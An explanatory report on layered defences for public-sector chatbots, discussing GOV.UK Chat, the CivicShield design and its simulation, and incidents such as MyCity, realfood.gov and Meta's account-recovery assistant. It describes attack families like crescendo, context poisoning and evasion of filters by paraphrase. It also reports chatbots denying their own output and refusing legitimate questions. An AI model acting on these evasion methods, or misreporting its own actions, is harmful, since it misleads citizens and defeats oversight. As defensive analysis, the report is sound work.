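# Layered defences against prompt injection and misuse in public-sector chatbots

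## Citizen-facing chatbots, the attacks on them and the proposed layers

A citizen-facing government chatbot answers the public's questions about taxes, benefits, licences and other services in ordinary language. Current chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn from huge collections of text to produce fluent replies. Public bodies usually connect the model to official guidance so that its answers are based on published rules. Anyone can type anything into the chatbot, and some people try to make it produce output it should refuse to give. Some of the documents it reads may also contain instructions that nobody in government wrote.

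Designers respond by stacking layers of defence, each with its own input, test and output. In current proposals, some layers limit what the chatbot can access, filter the raw text of a message, screen its meaning, or check documents and drafted answers. Others track the whole conversation, look for unusual behaviour, compare several models, or hand doubtful cases to a person.

### From question to answer in GOV.UK Chat

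GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, is in the GOV.UK mobile app. It uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches relevant documents and gives them to a language model as the basis for its answer. Its makers have published enough detail for an outsider to follow how it handles a question from start to finish.

A simple program scans each user's question for phone numbers, email addresses, card numbers and other common formats of personal data. If it finds even one match, it rejects the question and tells the user. Only questions that pass this scan are stored, according to the tool's official record from October 2025, the Government Digital Service's *DSIT* (DSIT is the science and technology department).

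One of Anthropic's Claude language models then sorts the question by intent, a step the engineers call routing. The model picks from a fixed set of response strategies. A greeting gets a greeting, a request for personal advice gets a polite suggestion of what to do next, and a question about services goes on to the search. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) also describes a guardrail that blocks inappropriate questions before the model writes any answer. A guardrail is a check, often run by a language model, on a user's question or a drafted answer.

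The search matches questions to passages of guidance by meaning rather than exact wording. An embedding model turns the question into a list of numbers representing its meaning (an embedding), and the search looks for passages with similar embeddings. In October 2025 the index held about 100,000 of the more than 700,000 pages on GOV.UK. The indexed pages were split at their headings into roughly 700,000 passages. The team leaves out types of document that are likely to contain personal data and weights the results towards current and authoritative pages.

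The best passages go to the language model with instructions to answer only from them and to cite the pages it uses. Where the guidance covers only part of a question, the model gives a partial answer. Another model then checks the draft for advice, tone, language and quality. If the draft passes, the user receives the answer with links to the source pages.

None of this involves deciding claims or changing anyone's record, which limits what an attacker could gain. That may change, because the Government Digital Service plans "agentic answers" for March 2027 on its public roadmap, with a technical design that leaves room for further agentic features. It has also begun experimenting with assistants that complete tasks for the user.

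GOV.UK Chat is new and, so far, fairly small. Two pilots drew more than 10,000 users and 26,000 questions (Government Digital Service, *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat*, 2026). The service opened quietly to app users on 26 March 2026 and launched officially on 14 May. Between those dates, more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions (Government Digital Service, *Answers in seconds, 24/7*, 2026). The app had 563,000 registered users at that point (Trendall, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, 2026). Users sign in with a government account and then opt in to the chatbot (government press release, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*). In August 2026, *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (Government Digital Service, 2026) still called the tool experimental.

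### Injection, jailbreaks and misuse

Prompt injection is text that a language model treats as an instruction even though the text's author has no authority to instruct the model. In direct injection, the user types the instruction. In indirect injection, the instruction is in a document, web page or file that the chatbot reads, and the user may not know it is there.

A service's exposure to indirect prompt injection depends on what it reads. GOV.UK Chat draws only on guidance published on GOV.UK, so an outsider would first have to get text onto a government page. The US government's America.gov, which opened on 29 September 2026, takes in more material. It draws on more than 29,000 official sources and accepts PDF files from users, according to *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026). A citizen could unknowingly upload a file that someone else had tampered with.

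A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get output that the chatbot should refuse. Many jailbreaks use direct injection, but some rely only on persuasion or an invented scenario. The Government Digital Service has used two definitions of jailbreaking. Its 2025 record defines it as eliciting any output outside the tool's intended use, while its account of the pilots uses a narrower definition, tricking the system into an inappropriate or harmful response. Using the narrower definition, it counted 508 attempts and reported that none succeeded.

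Misuse covers any use outside the service's purpose, whether or not the user tricks the chatbot. Within a day of its launch, the America.gov chatbot rewrote the poem that closes the video game Minecraft, then denied having done so (Dent, 2026, *The US government's new AI chatbot gives Minecraft's end poem a bureaucratic*). Nobody was harmed, but accepting off-topic requests also lets harmful ones through.

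A multi-turn attack spreads over several messages, each of which may look harmless. It works because a chatbot uses the earlier conversation as input each time it answers. The user guidance *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) presents this as a feature, since earlier messages give context for new questions, but recommends clearing the chat when changing the subject. An attacker can use the same context to make a later harmful request more likely to succeed.

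The fullest list of such attacks aimed at government services comes from Patil (2026), in *CivicShield*, a preprint that proposes a seven-layer defence for them. It has eight families. In a crescendo attack the user starts with innocent questions and escalates by small steps, pointing back to the model's own replies. Puzzle decomposition splits one harmful request into fragments that mean little alone. In an echo chamber attack the user coaxes out a mildly improper reply and then cites it as precedent for a worse one. Two other families go through material and not through argument: context poisoning plants text in the documents that the chatbot retrieves, and tool-chain attacks combine harmless software tools into a harmful sequence. (GOV.UK Chat, which takes no actions for users, offers little to the last of these.)

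An adaptive attacker knows or learns how the defences work and changes tactics in response. Patil assumes an adaptive attacker who knows the general architecture but not the model's internal parameters or the cryptographic keys. This assumption seems right for a public service, since governments publish a good deal about how their chatbots work.

### Why the model cannot sort instructions from data

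When the model answers, it receives the operator's instructions, the retrieved passages, the earlier messages and the new question as one long sequence of text. Developers can mark where each part begins and train the model to give the operator's part priority, but this is a learned tendency that no separate mechanism enforces. The model may therefore follow text in a document if it looks enough like an instruction.

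Patil compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which a value typed into a web form runs as a database command. Database engineers prevent this by sending the command and the value separately, so that the database never interprets the value as code. Language models have no equivalent, because instructions and data both arrive as natural language. GOV.UK Chat gives its model passages in a structured format with labelled fields, which keeps the input consistent, but the model still receives the labels and their contents in the same stream of text.

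The remaining defences either filter, screen or reread text to make attacks less likely to succeed, which will sometimes fail, or sit outside the model and restrict what it could do if manipulated. Testers of GOV.UK Chat, including the UK's AI Security Institute, found it resilient overall but also pointed out, in the words of the Government Digital Service, that "it's not possible to guarantee no jailbreaking attempts will be successful".

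### Wrong answers without an attacker

A chatbot can do damage even when nobody is attacking it. In the GOV.UK pilots, about one answer in ten fell short of the accuracy standard, often because it covered only part of the question. Most layers of a security stack don't address such errors, and two American cases illustrate how they differ from attacks.

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in September 2023 to help business owners with city rules. When reporters asked it ordinary questions in 2024, it said that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with federal housing vouchers and that shops could refuse cash, both of which are illegal. It also gave answers that would have led employers to take a cut of their workers' tips. These examples come from The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot*. The reporters didn't trick the chatbot, so a business owner asking the same questions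 would have received the same answers.

The city added disclaimers and narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would answer, but this caused new problems, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation’s* (2025). The chatbot refused to answer a question about business waste the first time and answered it in detail the second. Changing the order of a few words in a question about summer camps turned a useless reply into a useful one. The chatbot failed to answer 23 of 48 questions that it should have answered. The city's technology office put accuracy above 95%, but when the auditors recalculated it for August 2025 using all questions asked, they got between 84.8% and 92.7%.

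A new mayor then singled out closing the chatbot as a way to save money, and the city had taken it down by 4 February 2026. Patil lists MyCity among the consequences of weak chatbot security and describes an "emergency shutdown". Neither description fits The Markup's reporting, in which no attacker was involved and the chatbot stayed online for about two years after the first complaints.

The layer most likely to have helped is a check of each drafted answer against the city's own rules, provided that the search had fetched the right rule. Comparing answers from several models might have exposed some of the errors. Human approval, which CivicShield reserves for critical matters such as legal rights, might also have caught some if the software had recognised the questions as legal ones. Limits on access would not have helped, because the chatbot's errors did not depend on special access. Perimeter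 filters, conversation tracking and anomaly detection would not have helped either, because they look for signs of hostility and the questions showed none. Stricter screening of questions would probably have made matters worse, because the chatbot was already turning away many legitimate questions.

The second case is realfood.gov, the US government's site for its dietary guidelines. In February 2026 it invited visitors to ask questions about food and sent whatever they typed, with no limit on topic, to Grok, the general-purpose chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. 404 Media's *RFK Jr's Nutrition Chatbot Recommends Best Foods to Insert Into Your Rectum* reported that the chatbot recommended foods for rectal insertion and answered a question about the most nutritious part of the human body to eat. Government Executive's *Trump’s nutrition website directs users to Elon Musk’s Grok* reported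 that the government did not answer questions about guardrails. After those questions arrived, the site removed Grok's name but continued to send visitors to it.

This was simple misuse, and a layer that compares each question with a list of permitted topics would have stopped much of it. A check on drafted answers could have caught more. Tracking the conversation would have added little, because one blunt question was enough. The main obstacle, however, was that a site that redirects visitors to another company's product cannot add its own layers and must rely on whatever safeguards that company has chosen.

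### What a public body stands to lose

Readers take a government chatbot's answers, and even its refusals, as the government's official position, whatever the disclaimer says. That is why a change in America.gov's answers made international news. The chatbot at first contradicted false claims by President Trump about the 2020 election and then stopped answering some political questions, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). Its answers will carry more authority as people reach more services through the chatbot. Robles (2026) reported in *White House launches AI-powered ‘America.gov’ digital front door* that an executive order signed at the launch requires agencies to integrate many of their services with the new site.

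Legal liability is less settled. Patil cites a Canadian tribunal ruling that ordered Air Canada to pay 812 Canadian dollars after its chatbot gave a customer wrong advice about bereavement fares. That case involved a private airline and a paying customer, so it is at most weak evidence of how a ministry that publishes free guidance would be treated.

Personal data is a more immediate concern. People volunteer it even in public, and GOV.UK staff had to remove personal details from a reader's comment on their blog post about the pilots. Users' questions and the chatbot's answers are stored for 12 months, and any personal data that the first scan misses goes to the language model. The realfood.gov arrangement protected personal data even less. Government Executive found that Grok's maker trains its models on conversations unless the user changes a setting or switches to a private mode, both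 of which require an account.

People annoyed by a shop's chatbot can go to another shop, but they can't switch to another tax authority. Helplines remain open in Britain, but some government call centres take around 100,000 calls a day, and the chatbot is partly meant to relieve them. The app already excludes some people because on Android it needs version 10 or later, according to Computer Weekly. Wrongly refusing those who can use it is a failure of public service. The New York City Comptroller's auditors expected MyCity's sensitivity to wording to disadvantage people with learning disabilities and those who speak English as a second language the most. The false alarm rate (the share of legitimate questions or conversations that a defence flags or blocks) therefore matters about as much here as the detection rate (the share of attacks that it flags or blocks).

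### CivicShield and its simulation

Patil published CivicShield as sole author in March 2026, and no government has deployed it. He argues that a single defence is not enough, citing work by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, who broke 12 published defences with attack success rates above 90%. (The attack success rate is the share of attacks that produce the output or action the attacker wanted.) He proposes borrowing from fields that have long dealt with unreliable parts, such as aviation, network security and immunology.

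Layer 1 gives each conversation a token that lists the databases and tools it may use. Layer 2 cleans the incoming text and compares it with known attack patterns. Layer 3 analyses the meaning of messages. Layer 4 keeps a running risk score, based on suspicion so far, and a running trust level, which determines how much the user may do. Layer 5 looks for statistically unusual behaviour. Layer 6 has several models check one another on risky or high-stakes questions, and layer 7 brings in a person. The system can pass a question and answer it normally, flag it and answer under closer watch, block it and refuse to answer, or escalate it to staff.

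The design follows a model from accident research in which each layer is a slice of cheese with holes, and an attack gets through only where all the holes line up. The chance of that is tiny if the layers fail independently, but much larger under common-mode failure, when several layers fail on the same input for the same reason. Patil concedes that layers 3, 4 and 5 all depend on interpreting language and could fail together.

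CivicShield tags retrieved text as untrusted in layer 3 and checks facts in layer 6, but has no separate layer for retrieved documents and drafted answers. Routine questions skip layer 6. GOV.UK Chat has far fewer layers but checks every answer before release. The evidence from MyCity suggests that this is the better use of effort for preventing ordinary mistakes.

The evidence for CivicShield comes from a simulation that simplified layers 2 to 5 and left out layers 1, 6 and 7. Layer 2 was a list of 20 text patterns plus some decoding of disguised text. Layer 3 was a small general-purpose embedding model that compared each message with the averages of a few sets of 15 reference sentences. Layer 4 was a running score, and layer 5 was a set of six statistics per conversation. Except in a small follow-up test, no chatbot was connected to the layers, so the simulation measured what they flagged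 and blocked, not what a user would have obtained from a chatbot.

Patil ran 1,436 scenarios, 716 of them adversarial and 720 benign. Of the adversarial ones, 516 come from two public collections of harmful requests, HarmBench (416) and JailbreakBench (100), each submitted unchanged as a single message. Most of them have little to do with government services and contain no trick, so they test for misuse more than for injection. He generated the other 200 himself:

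- 40 direct injections
- 20 attacks in disguised text
- 90 multi-turn attacks
- 50 imitations of the two public collections

Every multi-turn attack in the test came from the designer of the defence. The test has no category for instructions planted in documents, so it does not cover indirect injection.

The benign half is similarly skewed. It consists of 450 prompts from XSTest, a collection of harmless questions that sound dangerous, 100 harmless requests from JailbreakBench, 150 invented conversations about government services and 20 invented single questions. Only the last two groups, 170 scenarios, come close to what a citizen might ask. The 150 conversations also supplied layer 5 with its baseline of normal behaviour, so its false alarm rate on them is probably lower than it would be on new conversations. The four layers together flagged 72.9% of the adversarial scenarios, a figure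 that depends heavily on the mix of scenarios tested.

The layers take in different things, and each has a characteristic way of failing.

| Layer | Input | Target | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access limits (CivicShield layer 1) | The conversation's permissions and each request for data or tools | Data and actions beyond the service's remit | False or harmful text that needs no special access |
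| Perimeter filtering (layer 2) | The raw text of a message | Known attack phrases, disguised text, floods of messages | The same attack in fresh wording |
| Semantic screening (layer 3) | The meaning of the user's question | Harmful or off-topic requests | Harmful intent in everyday vocabulary |
| Checks on documents and answers (parts of layers 3 and 6) | Retrieved passages and the drafted answer | Planted instructions, unsupported claims, leaked personal data | Errors in the guidance itself, or a relevant rule that the search never fetched |
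| State tracking (layer 4) | The sequence of messages, with risk score and trust level | Gradual escalation over many turns | Single-message attacks, and attacks split across fresh conversations |
| Anomaly detection (layer 5) | Statistics of conversations and users | Patterns unlike normal use, including new ones | Attacks paced and phrased like ordinary questions |
| Multi-model consensus (layer 6) | Answers and safety verdicts from several models | Mistakes peculiar to one model | Common-mode failure: all the models make the same mistake |
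| Human escalation (layer 7) | Conversations that earlier layers flag, with their history | Cases that software cannot settle | Anything that no earlier layer flagged |

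## Limiting what the chatbot can reach and do

Designers set access limits on the assumption that some attack will eventually fool the model. Ordinary software outside the model restricts which data the chatbot can reach and which actions it can take, without needing to recognise the attack. No wording in a message can change that software's rules.

### The argument for limiting consequences

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that developers should treat a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with less authority manipulates into using its authority on their behalf. Developers can usually repair this flaw in conventional software, but David C argues that in a language model they can only make it less likely and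 less harmful.

To estimate the potential harm, he says organisations should ask what an attacker could do with direct access to any tool the chatbot calls based on the model's output. He therefore wants designers to rely more on deterministic safeguards, meaning fixed rules in ordinary code that prompts cannot change. If the remaining risk is still too high, a language model may be the wrong technology for the job. He also recommends logging failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several tries and the early ones may show up in the logs.

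David C passes on a rule of thumb from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, a benefits chatbot would lose access to the citizen's record while reading a letter from an unknown sender. But the citizen may want the chatbot to compare the letter with the record. One way round this is to have a separate model, with no tools, read the letter and pass on only a few fixed fields, such as a date and an amount. For fuller designs, David C points to two 2025 papers, one by Debenedetti and colleagues and one by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues. The second matches architectures to situations.

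Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reach a similar position from the theory of permissions in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources. They treat prompt injection as a way round authorisation, in which untrusted text gets the model to act with the user's authority. They want software to check every tool call as the model makes it, rather than rely on a broad credential issued at the start. The check should cover both the authority the user delegated and the origin of the text that prompted the call. For example, a request for a file the user is allowed to see can still fail if a stranger's document triggered it.

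The same review lists limits on aggregation as one of the main unsolved problems. A chatbot that is allowed to look up only one address at a time can still disclose many addresses if nothing limits the total.

### CivicShield's first layer

Patil calls layer 1 of CivicShield a zero-trust foundation, meaning it trusts no user, model or data source by default. At the start of a session, the system issues a capability token, a cryptographically protected list of which databases the session may query, which software interfaces it may call and what classification of information it may see. When the model proposes a lookup, software checks it against the token and either runs or refuses it. A user who convinces the model that he is an administrator gains no extra access, because the token hasn't changed.

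Patil estimates that this layer adds almost nothing to running costs and has a false alarm rate (legitimate questions blocked) of about 0%, reasoning that the software never rejects a valid token. That is true of the cryptography, but officials can still make mistakes in the list of permissions. If the list omits a database people need, the layer will block every legitimate request for it. Patil's simulation left this layer out, so it tested neither figure.

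The bigger weakness is that the token, as Patil describes it, lists databases and interfaces but not individual records. If the model is fooled, a session with permission to query the payments database could query somebody else's payments. Preventing this requires the kind of check that Surapani and colleagues propose, on the specific record in each call.

Session isolation keeps each conversation in its own security context, so that a successful attack on one can't spread to others. It protects against one user altering what another user's chatbot remembers, but it can't protect anything that sessions share. If an attacker plants an instruction in the shared store of guidance, every session that retrieves that passage receives the instruction. Isolation also does little against an attacker who probes the defences in several sessions and then opens a new one for the real attack. Patil counts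 this among the hardest cases for his design.

The fourth measure is a set of safe defaults, borrowed from nuclear engineering. If the safety classifier fails, the chatbot refuses to answer. If the software that tracks the conversation reaches an undefined state, it ends the session. If confidence is low, the user gets a generic reply and an offer of human contact. These defaults make the service less available. A fault in one classifier could turn away every citizen at once, and Patil's list of attackers' aims includes wearing down a service by repeatedly triggering its defences. Safe defaults also work only when the system detects a failure, and a fooled model produces fluent text with no error message.

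### What a signature on a prompt proves

CivicShield's layer 1 also includes signed prompts. Authorised administrators cryptographically sign the chatbot's standing instructions (the system prompt), and software verifies the signature before the instructions are used. The signature proves who wrote the instructions and that nobody has altered them since. It doesn't guarantee, as Patil claims, that user inputs "cannot override signed system instructions regardless of content", because the verified instructions enter the model as text alongside the user's text, and the model may still follow the user's text instead.

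The work that Patil cites for this feature is more careful. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, write: "We don't secure the LLM itself." They put their checks at the boundary between the model and its tools. In their scheme every prompt carries a policy, a list of allowed resources $A$, denied resources $D$ and constraints such as read-only access. When the model turns a user's request into a smaller task for a tool, the new task inherits its policy by these rules:

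$$A_{task} = A_{request} \cap A_{tool} \cap A_{organisation}$$

$$D_{task} = D_{request} \cup D_{tool} \cup D_{organisation}$$

A task may use a resource only if the policies for the citizen's request, the tool and the department all allow it. Suppose the request allows guidance and payment history, the tool can reach payment history and addresses, and the department allows everything except addresses. The task can then read only payment history. Each further step repeats the calculation, so permissions can shrink along a chain of tasks but never grow, whatever the model writes.

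The signing key belongs to the agent, the program that runs the model. If a planted sentence leads the model to propose a harmful lookup, the agent signs the proposal like any other, and the signature is valid. The inherited policy, not the signature, blocks the lookup, provided somebody thought to forbid it. Rajagopalan and Rao accept that their method does not verify intent or prevent the misuse of legitimate permissions, and they call writing policies its biggest limitation.

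The paper reports detecting every attack in six categories with no false alarms, and its worked examples end with the attack being blocked. But it leaves the full details of the evaluation for later, and one of its authors works for MACAW Security, whose platform runs the implementation. The mathematical argument about shrinking permissions is more convincing than the perfect detection rate.

Two other schemes place the check at different points. *Signed-Prompt* (2024) replaces sensitive commands, such as "delete", with rare strings of characters when they come from authorised users. It still relies on the model to act only on those strings, and it fails if a string leaks. *A2AS* (2025) attaches a hash, a short code computed from the prompt's content and origin, to each prompt so that software can reject altered prompts before the model reads them. A hostile message from a genuine user passes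 this check if it arrives unaltered.

For a chatbot with no tools, signed prompts mainly guard against tampering by insiders or contractors with access to the system prompt. Patil mentions this threat and describes his protection against it as partial. Signing prompts is a sensible precaution, but it does little to prevent direct injection by users.

### Three designs and their worst outcomes

The value of access limits depends on what the chatbot is for.

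| Design | Worst result of a successful injection | What can still limit the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Restates public guidance | False or offensive text in the government's name | Nothing private and no actions within reach |
| Reads the citizen's own record | Disclosure of personal data, possibly other people's | Software that ties every lookup to the signed-in person |
| Changes records or sends payments | A stolen account, a diverted payment or a false entry | Software that checks every change against details already on file |

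GOV.UK Chat, which reads only public guidance and takes no actions, has the first design. An attacker who extracted every passage behind an answer would get only text that anyone can read on the website. According to DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, the tool's official record, the surrounding program, not the model, runs the search, and staff view questions and answers through a separate application with its own sign-on and access log. None of this needs a capability token. The service is safer than the other two designs mostly because its makers limited what the model can reach and do.

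In the second design, the risk depends heavily on how the software identifies the user. If it takes the identity from the login, a user who hijacks the chatbot can retrieve only his own data, which he could have requested anyway. If the model fills in a reference number for each lookup, an attacker can retrieve someone else's data by getting the model to enter that person's number. Indirect injection is worse here, because the victim is an honest citizen whose data is already in the conversation. An attacker could plant instructions in an uploaded file to make the model send that data elsewhere, so the chatbot should have no means of sending anything out. Even then, the instructions could make it misreport the record, for instance by telling someone that a rejected claim had succeeded.

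The third design has produced a large and well-documented failure, though at a company rather than a government. *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access to Other People’s Instagram* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that Meta announced an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram in March 2026 that could help locked-out users recover their accounts. Attackers asked it to use their own email address for someone else's account, received the password reset link there and took over the account.

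The breach began on 17 April and Meta discovered it on 31 May, according to Gizmodo's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached Through Its AI Support*. Meta put the number of people potentially affected at 20,225, which is an upper bound because some of the resets may have come from the real owners. SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* listed the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior US Space Force official among those reportedly taken.

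Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, states that the assistant "functioned as intended" and that a separate piece of code failed to check properly whether the email address matched the one on file. By this account, the attack was misuse and not prompt injection, because the attackers made an ordinary request and the system granted it. Press reports said that hackers had tricked the chatbot, but Meta's explanation is more useful to anyone building such a service.

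Screening for hostile language would probably have caught little, because a locked-out user also asks for a reset link. A working comparison of the two email addresses would have stopped the attack however it was phrased, which strongly supports David C's emphasis on deterministic safeguards. But the safeguard that failed was also deterministic code. Moving a check out of the model stops attackers from persuading the model to skip it, but the code can still have bugs, and the check has to cover every route to the action. *Countermind* (Schwarz, 2025), a conceptual design for a layered defence, likewise states that its protection holds only if no request can reach the model by another path. Safe defaults might not have helped Meta either, because they need a component to report a failure, and this one seems to have let requests through without reporting any.

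A second, independent barrier did help. Meta says the attackers could log in only where the owner had not switched on two-factor authentication, which asks for proof of identity besides the password. However, Tangermann, citing 404 Media, reported that changing the email address let the attackers complete that step too. Meta disabled the tool on the day it discovered the attacks and cancelled the outstanding reset links.

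A government assistant that could change the bank account a benefit is paid into would face the same kind of request with higher stakes. Meta could lock an account and return it to its owner, but a department may not recover a diverted payment, and the claimant may need the money that week. This is a practical question because GOV.UK plans to move towards agentic features. Such an assistant would need at least a fresh identity check for each change, a notice sent to the contact details already on file and a delay before money moves. A member of staff would also need to approve the most serious changes.

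### Official words as a source of harm

A chatbot with no access to private data can still make false or offensive statements in the state's name, which is the usual objection to these limits. This is most of the danger for GOV.UK Chat, because the two risks DSIT lists in its record, jailbreaking and inaccurate answers, both concern what the chatbot writes. Capability tokens and session isolation don't address either risk. Against inaccuracy, DSIT offers testing, links to the source pages and a reminder to check them.

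The harm a chatbot's answer does depends largely on who reads it. In a direct injection, the first reader is the attacker, who knows how he got the answer. He can publish a screenshot, which embarrasses the department and may mislead people who don't know the background, but nobody has yet relied on the answer to make a claim or pay a tax bill. A citizen who receives a false answer, whether from planted text or an ordinary mistake, may well act on it. Patil cites tests by the Open Data Institute in which 11 language models answered 22,066 questions of the kind citizens ask. The models rarely declined to answer, and their errors included wrong advice on welfare eligibility and tax deadlines. A deadline missed because of wrong advice can cost a household as much as a stolen payment, and it is harder to detect because no record changes and no tool call fails.

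The objection is right about read-only chatbots, but it doesn't weaken the case for limiting assistants that can act, because they can do all of this damage and also move money. Designers can also limit what a chatbot can say. A chatbot that could only choose from answers officials had approved couldn't insult anyone or invent a tax rule, even under an attacker's control, though it could still choose the wrong answer. It would also lose much of the flexibility that leads governments to use a language model.

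## Perimeter filtering: cleaning and matching the raw text

Perimeter filters are the first defences that examine the message itself. Ordinary software counts its characters, cleans them up and compares them with stored patterns, without interpreting what the citizen means. This is fast, and Patil estimates that CivicShield's first two layers together add less than 1% to the cost of a model call. But he concedes that pattern matching is "trivially bypassed by paraphrasing" and leaves subtler attacks to later layers.

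### Length and rate limits

A length limit caps the number of characters in a message. It limits the cost of each model call and blocks attacks that need a very long message, such as an elaborate invented scenario, though an attacker can spread the text over several messages. CivicShield has a maximum length, but Patil gives no figure. If the cap is too low, people won't be able to paste in an official letter they don't understand.

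A rate limit caps how many messages one source may send in a given time. Against attackers, it mainly slows automated probing, in which a program sends thousands of variants of an attack and keeps whichever works. To enforce the limit, the software has to recognise which messages come from the same source. If users need no account, it must rely mostly on the IP address (the network address a request comes from) and browser cookies, which users can delete.

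GOV.UK's developer documentation, *Rate Limiting*, gives a limit of six requests a minute from each IP address for ordinary web forms. If a chatbot had the same limit, an attacker with 10,000 variants to try would need almost 28 hours from one address but only 17 minutes from 100. The servers that enforce the limit also don't share their counts, so one address could send 60 requests a minute by spreading them evenly over ten servers.

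The feedback form on GOV.UK uses a shared count and allows one request a minute. A chatbot could hardly be that strict, since people often type a follow-up within seconds. Everyone in a public library may also share one IP address, so one person could reach a tight limit and block everyone else there.

Rate limits do very little against multi-turn attacks. The crescendo attacks in Patil's simulation averaged about 12 messages, which an attacker could send in two minutes at six a minute.

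Rate limits are more useful when users have accounts. GOV.UK Chat users sign in, and according to DSIT's privacy notice, a code linked to the login groups each user's interactions. A limit could therefore apply to a user even when they change networks, and an attacker would need more accounts rather than more IP addresses to get around it.

Rate limits on individual users also protect everyone else's access. In June 2024, when GOV.UK Chat still ran on OpenAI's models, *Handling OpenAI Rate Limits within the GOV.UK Chat Application* (2024) recorded that OpenAI capped the service's calls per minute. Under a shared cap, one person who sends too many messages can use up the capacity that other citizens need. Patil did not simulate rate limits, so his results don't show how much they help.

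### Canonicalisation and the damage it can do

Canonicalisation converts different ways of writing the same text into one standard form, so that a disguised attack phrase matches the stored one. Patil cites research in which simple changes to characters got past six popular guardrail systems, in some cases every time.

CivicShield's design starts with a form of Unicode normalisation called NFKD. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, contains many variants of the same letter, such as circled and mathematical ones. NFKD replaces these variants with the plain letter and splits accented letters into a letter and an accent. It does not change lookalike letters from other alphabets, because they are separate letters in Unicode.

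The design also removes invisible characters, which take up no space on the screen but can keep a program from matching the word they interrupt. Patil doesn't list this step among those he simulated. The design also decodes Base64, a common way of writing data in 64 plain characters. The simulation added a step that turns digits back into the letters they resemble, so that "h4ck" becomes "hack".

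These cleaning steps can garble honest questions. For example, a citizen might ask how to get a P45, the form a British employer gives to someone leaving a job. A typical translation turns 4 into "a" and 5 into "s", so the cleaned question asks about a "Pas". If the chatbot searched for guidance with the cleaned question, it would probably find the wrong pages, and the citizen would not know why.

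| What the citizen types | Cleaning step | Cleaned copy |
|---|---|---|
| P45 | Digits to letters | Pas |
| £1,350 a month | Digits to letters | £i,eso a month |
| 2½ years | Unicode normalisation | 21⁄2 years |
| 10 m² | Unicode normalisation | 10 m2 |

Cleaning can do more damage to text in other scripts. NFKD splits each Korean syllable into its component letters, which look the same on screen but no longer match text stored the usual way. Many ordinary Persian words contain an invisible character, and removing it changes how the letters join. If a poorly designed program then discards every character outside the basic English set, it deletes the whole text of a question in Arabic.

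Patil estimates that layer 2 would block 0.5% of legitimate questions, and gives mangled scripts as one reason. But a garbled Arabic sentence is unlikely to match an English attack phrase, so the mangling seems to do its harm later, when another step reads the cleaned text. His diagram of the full system does show "canonical input" leaving layer 2.

It is safer to clean a copy of the message, use it for matching and then discard it. The simulation checked both the raw and the cleaned text against its patterns and flagged a message if either matched. The raw text is still needed because some patterns detect signs of disguise, such as Base64, that disappear when the text is decoded.

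The model should then receive the raw text, with the P45 intact. But if both comparisons miss a disguised instruction, the model gets it in full and may be able to decode it. This is probably the better risk for a public service, because later layers may still catch the attack, whereas cleaning would garble legitimate questions every day.

### Matching known attack phrases

A signature is a stored pattern for wording known from earlier attacks. The simulation's 20 signatures covered features such as attempts to override the chatbot's instructions, role-play set-ups and signs of encoding. Patil's results for layer 2 vary greatly with the type of attack.

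| Scenarios | Number | Flagged by layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injections | 40 | 52.5% |
| Attacks in disguised text | 20 | 45% |
| Multi-turn attacks that mix several methods | 20 | 60% |
| Gradual multi-turn attacks | 70 | 0% |
| HarmBench requests | 416 | 0% |
| JailbreakBench harmful requests | 100 | 0% |
| Imitations of the two collections | 50 | 4% |
| Benign scenarios | 720 | 0% |

The zeros for HarmBench and JailbreakBench are expected. Their harmful requests are plainly worded, with no disguise or attempt to override instructions, so they contain no signature to match. A list of forbidden topics would catch some of them, but a filter that blocked every mention of fraud would also block people who want to report it. Telling harmful requests from legitimate ones on the same topic requires a classifier based on meaning.

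The 52.5% detection rate probably overstates how well this layer works. Patil built the direct injections from known jailbreak patterns, which the signatures also describe, and the layer still missed 19 of the 40. An adaptive attacker would reword the attack until it passed, so I expect the detection rate against such an attacker to be far lower.

Layer 2 flagged about eight of the 716 adversarial scenarios (1.1%) that no other layer flagged. Patil describes these as encoded attacks that the cleaning exposed, but by his own figures at most one of them can have been an attack in disguised text, because Layer 3 flagged 17 of the 20 such attacks and all four layers together flagged 18. The others must have been mainly direct injections and mixed attacks.

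In this test, decoding disguised text added almost nothing to what layer 3 caught. But twenty invented attacks are too few to settle whether decoding helps, and there is some evidence that it does. Patil reports that canonicalisation caught 14% of the encoding attacks that had evaded the deeper layers of TRYLOCK, an earlier four-layer defence.

Zero false alarms out of 720 is good news, but it is still compatible with a true rate of about 0.5%. At that rate, GOV.UK Chat would have wrongly blocked about 75 of the more than 15,000 questions it received in its first seven weeks. The benign scenarios were also fairly easy for this layer, because most came from XSTest, whose questions don't resemble injections. A taxpayer's question about whether to disregard the instructions in an earlier letter comes much closer to a typical injection signature.

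Such mistakes matter more in layer 2 than in layer 3, because Patil's design blocks a message when layer 2 finds a match, while a single layer 3 flag only puts the conversation under closer watch. A service could keep the lightweight check and avoid the refusals by treating a match as a flag too.

GOV.UK Chat instead checks for jailbreaks with a separate call to a language model, which returns a pass or a fail, according to *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, developer documentation last updated in April 2026.

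### The personal-data check in GOV.UK Chat

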